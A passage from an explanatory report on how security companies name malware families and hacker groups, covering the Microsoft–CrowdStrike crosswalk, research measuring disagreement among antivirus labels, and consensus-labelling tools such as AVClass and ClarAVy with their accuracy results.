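The work still done centrally has kept up less well. NIST, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries in its National Vulnerability Database, slowed down sharply in early 2024, and a backlog of many thousands of entries built up. Companies have incentives to keep using CVE numbers, but those incentives don't fund the office that coordinates them, and CVE's funding has been precarious. In April 2025, CISA, which funds CVE, extended MITRE's contract to run it about a day before the contract would have expired.

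### A crosswalk for hacker groups

Security companies also name the groups behind attacks, and some of these groups have many aliases. On 2 June 2025 CrowdStrike (2025) and Microsoft, two of the largest security companies, announced a crosswalk that matches their names for the same groups without creating a common name or number. Microsoft names groups after weather, with Blizzard for Russia and Typhoon for China, and CrowdStrike names them after animals, with Bear for Russia and Panda for China. The crosswalk matches Microsoft's Midnight Blizzard to CrowdStrike's Cozy Bear, which other companies call APT29.

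Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* stresses that Microsoft and CrowdStrike were not creating a single naming standard, which CrowdStrike considers "not practical". Their analysts had matched the two companies' names for more than 80 groups by the time of the announcement. Secureworks, a security company, had already been publishing a table matching different companies' names since 2020, according to Sophos' *Threat Intelligence Executive Report* (2025). CrowdStrike criticizes most earlier attempts because outsiders had to judge from public reports whether two companies meant the same group, whereas here the companies' own analysts compared what they knew.

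The table that Microsoft publishes lists CrowdStrike's Labyrinth Chollima, a North Korean group, beside four Microsoft names: Citrine Sleet, Diamond Sleet, Jade Sleet and Moonstone Sleet. A reader can translate any of the four into CrowdStrike's name, but has no rule for choosing among them when translating Labyrinth Chollima into a Microsoft name. Many other rows, especially those for groups that Microsoft is still investigating, have no name from another company.

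The two companies have at least partly maintained the crosswalk. Microsoft (2026) published a version of its mapping file on 6 March 2026. The original ambitions were larger, as CrowdStrike planned a working group to maintain the mapping, and its executive Adam Meyers told CyberScoop he hoped for an independent resource that many companies would contribute to. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 told CyberScoop they were already taking part.

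In July 2026, however, Google introduced its own naming system. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaces the separate names that Mandiant and another Google team had used. Each group gets a two-word name, and the second word usually indicates a country, such as Relic for Russia or Castle for China. The Russian group that the two teams called APT44 and FrozenBarents is now Sandworm Relic. Google now has one name for the group instead of two, but everyone else has another alias to learn. SecurityWeek's *Google Adopts New Threat Actor Naming System* lists 12 more, including MITRE's identifier, G0034.

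TechRadar's *Google has a new way of talking about the latest cyber threats* (2026) observes that Google's announcement did not mention the crosswalk it had joined a year earlier. Google's platform still maps its names to older names and other companies' aliases. But Google gave up sequential numbers because defenders can't learn anything about a group from them, whereas MITRE had deliberately left information out of CME's numbers. A name that includes a country may have to change if investigators change their minds about who was responsible.

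Google also warns that exact matches between companies' groups are rarely possible, because no two companies see the same activity. Antivirus researchers who disagreed about a virus could exchange files and compare them, but a hacker group is a company's own judgement that the same people were behind a set of incidents. Another company may have seen only some of those incidents. A shared first word in two groups' names can also be misleading, since Google's Midnight Neptune is North Korean and Microsoft's Midnight Blizzard is Russian.

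## How much did the labels disagree, and in what ways?

Malware labels can disagree in three ways. Two companies may group the same files under different names, or aliases, such as Sunburst and Solorigate. One company may divide a group more finely than another, a difference in granularity. Or the groups may cut across each other, so that each company separates files that the other keeps together. From 2007 onwards, researchers tried to measure these disagreements and found that many groups cut across each other, a problem that no table of matching names can solve.

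### Counting the labels

For *Automated Classification and Analysis of Internet Malware* (2007), Bailey, Oberheide and colleagues ran five antivirus products on three collections of malware. The oldest had 3,637 files from 2004. The largest had 3,698 files from six months in 2006 and 2007, and the third was the 893 of those files from the first six or seven weeks.

They judged the labels by three criteria. Consistency means identical files must get the same label and similar files should. Completeness means as many files as possible get a label. Conciseness means there are enough labels to reflect the differences that matter, but no unnecessary ones. A product that called every file "malware" would be perfectly consistent and complete, so the first two criteria are not much use without the third.

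For the 2004 files, the number of labels varied enormously:

| Product | Different labels | Families |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec | 57 | 31 |
| McAfee | 116 | 34 |
| Trend Micro | 416 | 46 |
| ClamAV | 590 | 41 |
| F-Prot | 1,216 | 37 |

F-Prot used 21 times as many labels as Symantec for the same files, mostly because its labels made finer distinctions. To count families, Bailey and colleagues kept only the readable part of each label, so W32-Sdbot.AC and Sdbot.42 both became "sdbot". The products then looked much more alike.

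But two products can have a similar number of families without having the same families. Bailey and colleagues found many files that one of F-Prot, McAfee and ClamAV placed in the SDBot family and another called something else.

They also tested whether products grouped files the same way, even if they used different names. For every pair of files to which one product gave the same label, they checked whether another product also gave both files a single label. For example, McAfee called two files W32-Blaster-worm-a, while F-Prot and Trend Micro called both msblast, which counts as agreement. ClamAV called one blaster and the other dcom.exploit, apparently after the Windows flaw that the Blaster worm used, and that counts as disagreement.

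F-Prot grouped together only 13 per cent of the pairs that McAfee grouped together, while McAfee grouped together 50 per cent of F-Prot's pairs. Some asymmetry was likely, because F-Prot had ten times as many labels and therefore smaller groups. But if F-Prot had simply divided McAfee's groups more finely, McAfee would have kept all of F-Prot's pairs together, rather than half of them. F-Prot and ClamAV came much closer to differing only in granularity. ClamAV kept together 96 per cent of F-Prot's pairs, while F-Prot kept together 57 per cent of ClamAV's.

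These percentages mostly describe the largest groups, because a group of 100 files contains 4,950 pairs and a group of ten contains only 45. The test also partly measures detection rather than labelling. Symantec detected only one of the two Blaster files, and Bailey and colleagues counted this as an inconsistent label. This made little difference for the 2004 files, since every product detected more than 93 per cent of them. It would matter much more for the newest collection, where the products missed between a fifth and a half of the files.

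In another test, Bailey and colleagues ran the files from the largest collection in a virtual machine and recorded what each one changed on the system. About 2,200 files behaved exactly like at least one other file. The products gave files with identical behaviour the same label only 31 to 68 per cent of the time. Symantec scored highest, but it also had the fewest labels, and a product that gave every file the same label would have scored 100 per cent. Identical behaviour also doesn't prove that two files share code, which is how G DATA defines a family. So the result shows that the labels were a poor guide to behaviour, but not that they were wrong about families.

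### Groups that cut across each other

In *Finding Non-trivial Malware Naming Inconsistencies* (2011), Maggi, Bellini and colleagues separated differences in granularity from more serious disagreements. They used VirusTotal, an online service that scans a file with many companies' antivirus engines and shows the label from each. In September 2010 they collected the labels that Microsoft, Kaspersky, Avast and the Chinese company Antiy gave to 98,798 samples. Kaspersky used 2,122 different labels for these samples and Antiy used 23,603.

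Like Bailey and colleagues, they ignored the names and compared only which samples each company grouped together. An inconsistency is weak if one company splits another's group into several smaller ones, and strong if two companies' groups overlap but neither contains the other.

Maggi and colleagues also defined two measures of how far apart two companies' naming schemes are. One of them, the naming distance, uses the distance between two groups of samples, which is one minus the fraction of their combined samples that appear in both. For each group, they find the distance to the nearest group in the other company's scheme. They average these distances for each company and then take the mean of the two averages. A naming distance of zero means that the companies group the samples identically, and one means that no group in either scheme shares a sample with any group in the other.

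The scatter measure is the number of groups in the other scheme needed to cover one group, averaged in the same way. Its lowest value is one.

Suppose there are six samples. Company A has two groups, {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and company B has three, {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}.

| Group | Nearest group in the other scheme | Distance to it | Groups needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: {1,2,3} | {1,2} | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 2 |
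| A: {4,5,6} | {5,6} | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 2 |
| B: {1,2} | {1,2,3} | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 1 |
| B: {3,4} | Either of A's groups | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 2 |
| B: {5,6} | {4,5,6} | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 | 1 |

The average distance is 0.33 for A's groups and 0.47 for B's, so the naming distance is about 0.40. Covering one of A's groups takes an average of 2 of B's, and covering one of B's takes an average of 1.33 of A's, so the scatter is about 1.67. The inconsistency is strong because B groups sample 3 with 4 but not 2, while A groups it with 2 but not 4.

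Neither measure alone shows whether an inconsistency is weak or strong. If B's groups were {1,2}, {3}, {4,5} and {6}, each would fit inside one of A's groups, so all the inconsistencies would be weak. Yet the naming distance would be about 0.42, slightly higher than in the strong case, and the scatter would be 1.5.

Maggi and colleagues therefore also drew a graph for each pair of companies, with a line between any two groups that shared a sample. Two groups match exactly if they connect only to each other. One group connected to several smaller ones is a weak inconsistency, and a connected set with more than one group from each company is a strong inconsistency.

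Exact matches were generally more common than inconsistencies, but the inconsistencies were large. A few odd samples can link big groups that otherwise have little in common, so Maggi and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing links where the shared samples made up less than 40 per cent of either group. Even then, the average strong inconsistency involved about 18 groups between Antiy and Kaspersky, the two most similar companies, and about 54 between Antiy and Avast.

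Maggi and colleagues looked up Microsoft's labels for 50 samples that Kaspersky had grouped as Packed-Klone. Microsoft had spread them over eight groups, including two families of worm, Renocide and Pushbot, and a password stealer called Frethog. "Packed" describes how a file is disguised, so Kaspersky seems to have sorted these samples by their disguise and Microsoft by the malware underneath. Both are reasonable ways to sort files, but they produce different groups.

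The graphs used complete labels, including the variant, so some of the tangles may consist of variants of a single family. The scatter measure gives some evidence of disagreement about families, since one company's family typically corresponded to two to five of another's. Rashed and Suarez-Tangil's *An Analysis of Android Malware Classification Services* later compared families in 2.47 million samples of Android malware. No two engines had more than 29 per cent of families in common, partly because no two engines both flagged more than 52 per cent of the samples. Rashed and Suarez-Tangil still found discrepancies when they ignored the names and compared only how the engines grouped the samples.

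Bontchev had expected variants to cause most of the confusion, but in Maggi and colleagues' data the naming distance was, if anything, lower for variants than for families. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because the researchers pooled very small groups, which may have hidden some disagreements about variants. Their method also ignores the names themselves, so it can't detect swapped letters, which were a large part of what worried Bontchev. It would count Microsoft and Fortinet, which swapped Graweg.A and Graweg.B, as agreeing perfectly.

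Another limitation is that Maggi and colleagues used samples that most of the four companies detected, so their results may not hold for more obscure malware. In *On the Lack of Consensus in Anti-Virus Decisions* (2016), Hurier, Allix and colleagues found that engines disagreed more about the names of Android malware that was more widely recognised. They scored disagreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every engine that detected an app gave it a different label. The score was 0.77 for apps that at least one engine flagged, but 0.87 and 0.95 for two smaller collections of more widely recognised malware. However, they counted any difference in spelling or punctuation as a different label, so aliases and formatting account for an unknown part of the disagreement.

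### What a crosswalk can fix

A crosswalk can fully resolve aliases. If two companies have the same groups under different names, each name in one scheme matches exactly one name in the other, so anyone can translate in either direction.

With a weak inconsistency, translation works only from the narrower names to the broader one, as with Microsoft's four names for CrowdStrike's Labyrinth Chollima. Maggi and colleagues found that Kaspersky kept a backdoor called Rst in one group, while Antiy divided it into five. People who need only the broader group can use the broader name.

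A crosswalk can't resolve a strong inconsistency. Suppose that in the six-sample example, B calls the group {3,4} Bravo, and A calls its two groups Xray and Yankee. The crosswalk has to list Bravo beside both Xray and Yankee. Someone with sample 3 needs "Xray" and someone with sample 4 needs "Yankee", but the name Bravo doesn't distinguish the two samples, so both people have to go back to the file.

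Translating labels back and forth makes the mismatch worse. A reader who starts with Xray, which contains samples 1, 2 and 3, has to look at B's groups {1,2} and {3,4}. The 4 in {3,4}, which B calls Bravo, belongs to Yankee, and Yankee leads to {5,6}. The reader started with three samples and ends up with all six. Maggi and colleagues saw this in real labels too, and concluded that there may be no subset of malware that two companies can map consistently.

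They suggest merging groups as a remedy. If A merged Xray and Yankee, all of B's groups would fit inside the result and the inconsistency would become weak. But A would lose a distinction it presumably had a reason to make. That might be acceptable for two groups, but is much less attractive for 54 interconnected ones.

In *Beyond Labeling*, Nadeem, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2019) had two labels for each of 1,196 malware samples. One came from YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to recognise particular malware. The other came from a tool that picks the most likely family from VirusTotal's labels. The YARA rules put 29 samples in a family called Zeus-VM-AES. The tool gave these samples a total of seven family names, including Razy for ten of them and Gamarue for six, and found no family for four.

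On average, each YARA family corresponded to 4.2 of the tool's families, and each of the tool's families corresponded to 1.5 YARA families. If the tool had only made finer distinctions, the second figure would have been exactly 1, so some of the groups must cut across each other. Some of the apparent disagreement comes from placeholders such as Razy, which look like family names but aren't. A crosswalk that listed Razy as an alias for Zeus-VM-AES would spread the mistake of treating it as a family.

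### How often was the name right?

Finding out which companies are right requires comparing their labels with ground truth, not just with each other. Ground truth here means labels established independently, usually by expert analysis. In *AV-Meter* (2014), Mohaisen and Alrawi used more than 12,000 samples from 11 families that analysts had identified manually by examining the code and running the programs. They then looked up the labels from 48 engines on VirusTotal.

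The average engine gave the correct name to 25.9 per cent of the samples of Zeus, a well-known program that steals banking passwords. For JKDDoS, which attackers use to flood websites with traffic, the average was only 6.4 per cent. These are shares of all the samples, so a file that an engine missed counts the same as a wrong name. Mohaisen and Alrawi accepted common aliases, such as Zbot for Zeus, as correct.

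The averages hide big differences between engines. Symantec, Microsoft and PCTools each named more than 80 per cent of the JKDDoS samples correctly and Sophos named 42.3 per cent, but no other engine reached 5 per cent. Those four engines account for about 6.1 of the 6.4 percentage points in the JKDDoS average. McAfee was the best engine for Zeus, at 73.9 per cent, but scored below 5 per cent for JKDDoS. A researcher therefore can't rely on one good product for everything.

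However, at least one engine had the right name for 97.6 per cent of the Zeus samples and 95.2 per cent of the JKDDoS samples. It is hard to know which engine is right, and several research groups have written software to try to choose the correct name.

The engines also differed greatly in granularity. McAfee used 2,248 labels for the 3,458 samples of one family, Avzhan. Some other engines used one label for most of a family, but that label was often generic. One such label for Avzhan was Trojan.Win32.ServStart, which refers to how the program installs itself as a Windows service.

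Mohaisen and Alrawi warn that 11 families cannot represent the thousands an antivirus company deals with. Their choice of families probably makes the engines look better than they were. They left out other hand-identified samples because the families these belonged to had no well-known name to compare with the engines' labels, and the engines mostly gave them generic labels. The samples they used had also accumulated over 18 months, so the companies had had time to improve their labels.

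Some of the apparent errors may just be different names for the same family, though. Microsoft labelled 49 per cent of the samples in the N0ise family as Pontoeb. Mohaisen and Alrawi count N0ise among the families that the engines failed to label, but they also note that Pontoeb has the same functions. If Pontoeb is just Microsoft's name for N0ise, Microsoft labelled those samples correctly. Even with ground truth, somebody has to decide which names are aliases before scoring the engines.

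### The same file on different days

An engine can also change its own label for a file over time. In *A Study of the Relationship Between Antivirus Regressions and Label Changes*, Gashi, Sobesto and colleagues (2014) collected 2,185 malicious files with honeypots, which are decoy computers that invite attack. They submitted the files to VirusTotal every day as they collected them, over 135 days from November 2012, and counted how often each engine changed its label for a file from one day to the next.

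Agnitum changed a label once in the study period and Kaspersky ten times. F-Secure made 2,898 changes and one of McAfee's engines made 2,994, more than one per file. But Gashi and colleagues compared whole labels, so a new variant letter counted as much as a new family. A company could also reach a large total by renaming many files at once on a few days. The study shows that some engines' labels were unstable, but not how often those engines assigned a file to a different family.

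Labels change partly because an antivirus product has several ways of catching a file. *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses* (Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues, 2020) explains that a signature for known malware may produce a detailed name, while a heuristic, or rule of thumb, may produce only something like W32/Packed. A machine-learning component may report only a confidence score, such as 90 per cent. If a different component catches the file the next day, the label can change even though the file has not.

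Detection rates also change over time. Bailey and colleagues scanned their 893 files in November 2006 and again in March 2007. Four of the products detected more of the files the second time, but Symantec's rate fell from 76.9 to 52.4 per cent.

Zhu, Shi and colleagues tracked detection for much longer in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020). They had 65 engines on VirusTotal scan 14,423 files every day for over a year, and recorded only whether each engine called each file malicious. From day 50 to the end, at least one engine changed its verdict on more than nine-tenths of the files. In more than half of the changes, the engine returned to its earlier verdict the next day. About 15 per cent of the changes came without a change in the engine's version or update date, and Zhu and colleagues could not explain them.

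*Maat* (2020) points out that the overall result for a file can change even if no engine changes its verdict, because VirusTotal adds and removes engines. Maggi and colleagues note that VirusTotal runs command-line versions of the products, which may detect different files from the graphical versions that customers use. Botacin and colleagues checked their own results by running some of the products locally, but most studies of labels have relied on VirusTotal alone. Those studies are good evidence about the labels that researchers work with, but less direct evidence about what customers saw.

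According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier studies of family names scanned each file only once and did not consider that the names might change. Their own study covered a year but did not look at family names. So two research teams that collect family names for the same files a few months apart may get different results from the same engines, and it is hard to say how much the results would differ. The teams can at least record the date of each scan.

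## Can software recover the right name from conflicting labels?

Software can recover the right name for some files, but far from all. In a 2025 comparison, the most accurate tool correctly named 64 per cent of the files in one collection of malware and 57 per cent in another. Every tool in the comparison uses consensus labelling, which derives one label for a file from the conflicting labels of several sources. The tools read the labels that VirusTotal collects and never examine the file itself, so they can clear up differences in spelling, format and aliases, but they can't supply a name that no antivirus product has given.

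### How AVClass chooses a name

The best-known tool is AVClass, released in 2016. Researchers still use it to standardise family names, as in *LCC-LLM* (2026), a project on attributing malware with language models. *AVCLASS*, by Sebastián, Rivera and colleagues, uses ten labels for one adware program as an example.

| Product | Label | What is left | After aliases |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPRE | Outbrowse (fs) | outbrowse | outbrowse |
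| K7GW | Unwanted-Program (0049365d1) | 0049365d1 | 0049365d1 |
| F-Prot | W32/Solimba.B!Eldorado | solimba | firseria |
| Avira | PUA/Firseria.Gen | firseria | firseria |
| Avast | Win32:Solimba-D [PUP] | solimba | firseria |
| Kaspersky | not-virus:MSIL.Firseria.c | firseria | firseria |
| BitDefender | Gen:Adware.Solimba.1 | solimba | firseria |
| Agnitum | Trojan.Adware!VIApHWnNQWk | Nothing | |
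| Emsisoft | Gen:Adware.Solimba.1 (B) | Removed as a copy | |
| AVG | Outbrowse.Q | outbrowse | outbrowse |

AVClass gets from these labels to one name as follows:

1. It removes copied labels. Each company formats labels in its own way, so if two products print exactly the same one, they are probably not independent. Emsisoft adds "(B)" to the labels it copies, so AVClass strips that off before comparing.
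2. It cuts off the ends of some products' labels, where companies put rule numbers and similar clutter.
3. It splits the rest into words wherever there is a space or punctuation mark.
4. It throws out words of fewer than four characters and words on a list of generic terms, such as "trojan", "adware" and "unwanted".
5. It replaces known aliases with a single name, so Solimba becomes Firseria.
6. It counts the products behind each name, discards any name that only one product uses, and picks the most common.

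Firseria wins by five votes to two. Without the alias step, Solimba would have won with three votes, against two each for Firseria and Outbrowse. The winner needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other name. Sebastián and colleagues chose this rule because it is rare for more than half of the products to agree.

AVClass can build both of its lists automatically. To find generic terms, it takes samples whose families are already known and picks out words that appear in the labels of more than eight families. "Eldorado" sounds like a family name, but it is on the generic list because F-Prot's heuristic rules apply it to many kinds of malware. This method needs some correctly labelled samples, which are what AVClass is meant to produce, so Sebastián and colleagues used collections that other researchers had labelled.

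To find aliases, AVClass checks how often two names appear in the labels of the same files:

`alias(a, b) = files with both a and b ÷ files with a`

AVClass treats one name as an alias of another if more than 20 files have both names and more than 94% of the files with the first name also have the second. Suppose "zbot" appears in the labels of 1,000 files and "zeus" appears in the labels of 960 of them. That is 96%, so AVClass replaces "zbot" with "zeus". Sebastián and colleagues found 4,332 pairs of aliases this way, whereas one of the researchers had listed 133 by hand.

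### Breaking a tie

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer tool of the same name and uses a made-up scan report to show why aliases matter so much.

| Detection name | Family name in it | After aliases |
|---|---|---|
| TR/Andromeda.B | Andromeda | Andromeda |
| Trojan.Win32.Andromeda.xyz | Andromeda | Andromeda |
| Backdoor.Androm.99 | Androm | Andromeda |
| Win32/Gamarue.1234 | Gamarue | Andromeda |
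| Trj.Gamarue!1.23W | Gamarue | Andromeda |
| W32.TrojanDownloader.Wauchos.A | Wauchos | Andromeda |
| Trojan.TR/Backdoor.Gen | None | |
| Malware (ai Score=99) | None | |
| BehavesLike:W32/Zbot-abc | Zbot | Zbot |

On a raw count, Andromeda and Gamarue tie with two votes each, and Androm, Wauchos and Zbot have one each. But Androm, Gamarue and Wauchos are all aliases of Andromeda. Once the software counts the aliases as Andromeda, that name has six votes and Zbot, which is wrong, has one.

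It is hard to find the aliases without inventing false ones. AVClass tests how often one name occurs with another, but not the reverse. Suppose a rare name appears in 2,000 scan reports, and 1,920 of these also contain a common name that appears in 100,000 reports altogether. AVClass would merge the two because the rare name occurs with the common one 96 per cent of the time. But the common name occurs with the rare one less than 2 per cent of the time, so the rare name could easily belong to a separate family that some products label with the common name. ClarAVy merges two differently spelled names only if each occurs with the other more than 95 per cent of the time and each appears in more than 1,000 reports.

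ClarAVy can treat two names as aliases on the basis of a one-way relationship if the names also look alike. To score similarity, it divides the number of single-letter edits needed to turn one name into the other by the length of the shorter name, then subtracts the result from one. Androm needs three more letters to become Andromeda, so the score is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, which is below the required 0.6. *MalDICT* (Joyce, Raff and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper describing the tool, gives a score of at least 0.75 if one word contains the other. The similarity score multiplied by the rate of co-occurrence must also reach 0.5, so with a score of 0.75, Androm would count as an alias if at least two-thirds of the reports that contain it also contain Andromeda.

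ClarAVy also parses labels more carefully to find the family name, using 934 rules that its developers wrote by hand for the label formats of 103 products. In Exploit:Win32/MS08067.xyz, for instance, MS08067 is the number of a Windows vulnerability, though it looks like a family name. Parsing mistakes carry over into the search for aliases. When Joyce and colleagues ran AVClass's alias finder on about 40 million scan reports, it produced 4,117 new pairs, and at least 46 per cent of them included a meaningless suffix.

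Finally, ClarAVy counts related products as one vote, because companies license each other's detection engines, own several products or copy results. The 2023 paper lists 11 products that use BitDefender's engine to some degree. AVClass catches a copied label only if the text is identical.

### Weighing products by their mistakes

A vote gives every engine the same weight for every family. Only a few of the engines in Mohaisen and Alrawi's study could name the JKDDoS family, so a sensible method would give those few most of the weight for that family.

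ClarAVy bases its weighting on a method that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which researchers often use to combine answers from crowdsourced workers. For each product k, the method estimates a table of probabilities called a confusion matrix. An entry in the table, written πₖ(l | j), is the probability that the product gives the name l to a file that really belongs to family j. The method also estimates κ(j), the share of all files that belong to family j. If the products give a file the names c₁, c₂ and so on, then

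`P(family is j) ∝ κ(j) × π₁(c₁ | j) × π₂(c₂ | j) × …`

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The software calculates the right-hand side for each family and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. It skips antivirus products that gave no name.

For example, Citadel is a variant of Zeus that analysts treat as a separate family. Imagine that products A and B call most Citadel files Zeus, while product C is good at telling them apart:

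| True family | A and B print "Zeus" | A and B print "Citadel" | C prints "Zeus" | C prints "Citadel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Citadel | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

When A and B label a file Zeus and C labels it Citadel, a majority vote gives Zeus. If the two families are equally common, the formula gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.016 for Zeus and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576 for Citadel, so the probability of Citadel is about 97 per cent. This is because A and B usually label Citadel files Zeus too, whereas C rarely labels a Zeus file Citadel.

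The software estimates these tables and the true families together, because filling in the tables directly would require already knowing the families. It can start with provisional labels, such as the winners of a vote, and calculate each product's error rates as if those labels were right. It then uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

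This works well if products make different mistakes. But if nearly all of them call Citadel files Zeus, the provisional labels will be Zeus too, and C will look unreliable. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the products err independently for a given true family, so ClarAVy's treatment of related products matters.

The original method would be impractical for malware because, with 50,000 families and 103 products, its tables alone would take up more than a terabyte of memory. ClarAVy saves space by storing only pairs of families that appear together in at least one scan report, and by assuming that the right name is one of those in the report. Joyce and colleagues used it to label about 40 million files in roughly 38 hours.

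### How often the tools are right

Sebastián and colleagues tested AVClass on five collections of malware that other researchers had already sorted into families. They measured how well it grouped the files using precision and recall. To calculate precision, they matched each AVClass group to the true family it overlapped with most, added up the files in these overlaps, and divided by the total number of files. For recall, they instead matched each true family to the AVClass group it overlapped with most. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

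AVClass's F1 scores ranged from 62.3 per cent for a Windows collection called Malicia to 93.9 per cent for an Android collection called Drebin. Voting on the complete labels, without cleaning them first, scored only 4.6 and 56.6 per cent on the same collections, so the cleaning helps. Malicia's low score came mostly from missing one alias. About 59 per cent of its files belonged to a single family, Winwebsec, and adding that family's probable alias, Smartfortress, by hand raised the score by 18 points.

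Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) built a harder test in *MOTIF*. They went through thousands of reports that 14 security organisations had published over five years, and kept the 644 with a detailed technical analysis that clearly matched file hashes to families. The resulting collection, MOTIF, has 3,095 Windows files from 454 families. It also lists each family's known aliases (WannaCry has 15), so researchers can check whether a tool found the right name as well as the right group.

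AVClass named 46.78 per cent of the MOTIF files correctly. Joyce and colleagues also tried majority voting, which picks a name only if it has a clear majority. Majority voting was right for 1,178 files, wrong for 719 and undecided for the other 1,198. If the undecided files are left out, as is common practice, it was right 62.10 per cent of the time, but it named only 38 per cent of all the files correctly, which is worse than AVClass.

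MOTIF is a demanding test. Its files come from reports that security companies write about malware they consider important, and nearly a third are from groups that carry out targeted attacks. Most of the families have five files or fewer. But excluding the malware from targeted attacks raised majority voting's score to only 68.11 per cent of decided files, so this malware doesn't explain most of the errors.

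The 2025 ClarAVy paper compares several tools on MOTIF and on 9,847 files from Malpedia, Fraunhofer's database. These are the percentages of files that each tool named correctly:

| Tool | MOTIF | Malpedia |
|---|---|---|
| ClarAVy | 64.16 | 56.88 |
| ClarAVy with plurality voting | 60.00 | 51.23 |
| AVClass, lists rebuilt from 40 million scans | 54.09 | 44.08 |
| AVClass, default lists | 51.41 | 43.78 |
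| AVClass++, a fork of the original AVClass | 44.09 | 41.07 |
| Euphony | 29.23 | Ran out of memory |

On MOTIF, ClarAVy beat the better version of AVClass by about ten points. It was already nearly six points ahead with plurality voting, so that part of the gain came from better parsing and alias resolution. Weighting the products added the other four.

Euphony, which Hurier and colleagues released in 2017, links related scan reports in a graph, finds clusters in it, and gives each cluster its most common name. They designed it for Android malware, so a low score on Windows files may be weak evidence of how well it works on Android files.

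AVClass scored 51.41 per cent in the 2025 paper but 46.78 per cent in the MOTIF paper. Both papers used the same files and probably the same scans, since both report that 18.64 per cent of the scan reports lack the right name. However, the 2025 paper tested newer code, which merges AVClass with its successor AVClass2, and counted any alias of the right family as correct. Neither paper separates the effects of these two changes. Aliases could account for most of the gap, because giving AVClass the full list of aliases in the MOTIF paper raised its score to 50.6 per cent. But AVClass++, which derives from the old code, scored only 44.09 per cent even with any alias accepted, which suggests that the newer code made the difference.

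Some of ClarAVy's wrong labels name malware related to the correct family. It wrongly labelled 168 Malpedia files as Zeus, but 133 of them belonged to families built from Zeus's source code, such as Citadel. It also wrongly labelled 47 files as NukeSped, a family associated with the North Korean group Lazarus. Those files came from 33 other families, all of which analysts attribute to North Korean groups. An analyst would probably find these labels useful, even though the test counts them as errors.

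### Good groups with wrong names

AVClass's score of 46.78 per cent is much lower than its earlier F1 scores, but the two measure different things. F1 combines precision and recall, which here measure how well a tool groups files, not whether it names the groups correctly. A tool that gave every Zeus file the same wrong name, and gave that name to no other file, would score perfectly for that family. Even on MOTIF, AVClass's precision was 76 per cent and its recall 67 per cent.

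This happens with real labels too. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects 8,172 Android malware samples from 187 families, with labels taken from published expert reports. It also tests AVClass2, which gave the name Hqwar to 156 samples of AppLite and 49 of Geost. If these 205 samples were the whole test, recall would be 100 per cent because each family stays together, and precision would be 156/205, or 76 per cent, because the tool merged two families. The F1 score would be 86 per cent even though every name was wrong.

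Bai and colleagues also trained two malware classifiers on ClarAVy's labels and compared them with classifiers trained on expert labels for the same samples. They used only samples for which ClarAVy's confidence was at least 0.6. One classifier's grouping score was 97.7 per cent with ClarAVy's labels and 98.1 per cent with the experts'. But on a score that requires the exact name and gives every family equal weight, however few samples it has, the same classifier scored 52 per cent with ClarAVy's labels and 92 per cent with the experts'.

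Which score matters depends on the job. Good groups are enough for sorting a day's new files so that an analyst can look at one from each group, even if the names are odd. But an analyst needs the right name to look up a report on the malware or find out who is behind it.

### Checking votes against other votes

AVClass got its best F1 score on Drebin, which Sebastián and colleagues attribute to the fact that people had used antivirus labels to sort that collection into families. The same was true of Malheur, where AVClass scored 91.5 per cent. A tool that counts antivirus votes will naturally agree with reference labels made from antivirus votes. If most products gave a file the wrong name, the reference labels would contain the same error, and the tool's wrong answer would be scored as correct.

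This kind of circular evaluation is older than AVClass. In *Towards Consensus Labeling of Malware Threats*, Wang and Hu (2012) built a system at IBM that combined five antivirus engines' labels for 235,947 samples. They judged a consensus by how little it conflicted with the engines' own groupings. This measures how well the system summarised the engines' labels, but not whether those labels were right.

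A second, better test checked whether the system could match aliases listed in antivirus companies' malware encyclopedias. The system matched at least 74.5 per cent of them fully or partly, but full matches made up only 44 to 62 per cent, depending on the pair of engines. The companies had also written the lists themselves.

Expert reports only partly remove the circularity. Bai and colleagues point out that the analysts who write them may rely on antivirus tools or on each other's names. Experts can also disagree. One Android sample is called Youzicheng in a Kaspersky report and Cookiethief in an IBM report. Bai and colleagues found no evidence that the names were aliases, and left the sample out.

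### Leaving out the disputed files

Researchers often build a test collection by keeping only the files that antivirus products agree on. Those files may be unusually easy to classify, in which case any tool will do well on them.

In *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering* (2010), Li, Liu and colleagues looked for this bias in a well-known test. Another team had started with 14,212 samples and kept the 2,658 for which most of six antivirus scanners agreed. That team's malware-clustering tool had an F1 score of 0.956 on those samples. Li and colleagues tried the same samples with methods for detecting plagiarised software. Although these methods were not designed to handle malware's disguises, one scored 0.960, which suggests that the samples were easy to cluster.

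Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 1,114 samples from another source, for which four scanners agreed on the family. If agreement selects easy samples, the tools should have done well again, but the malware tool scored 0.63 and the plagiarism detectors about 0.61. They concluded that the results neither confirmed nor refuted their suspicion.

Li and colleagues found another reason for the high scores. Two families made up three-quarters of the first collection, and uneven family sizes make it easier to get a good score by luck. Suppose there are eight files, seven from one family and one from another. Any division into a group of seven and a group of one has precision and recall of at least 7/8. With two families of four, a bad split into two groups of four can score as low as 4/8. When Li and colleagues cut the two big families down to 200 samples each, the malware tool's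 score fell from 0.956 to 0.815.

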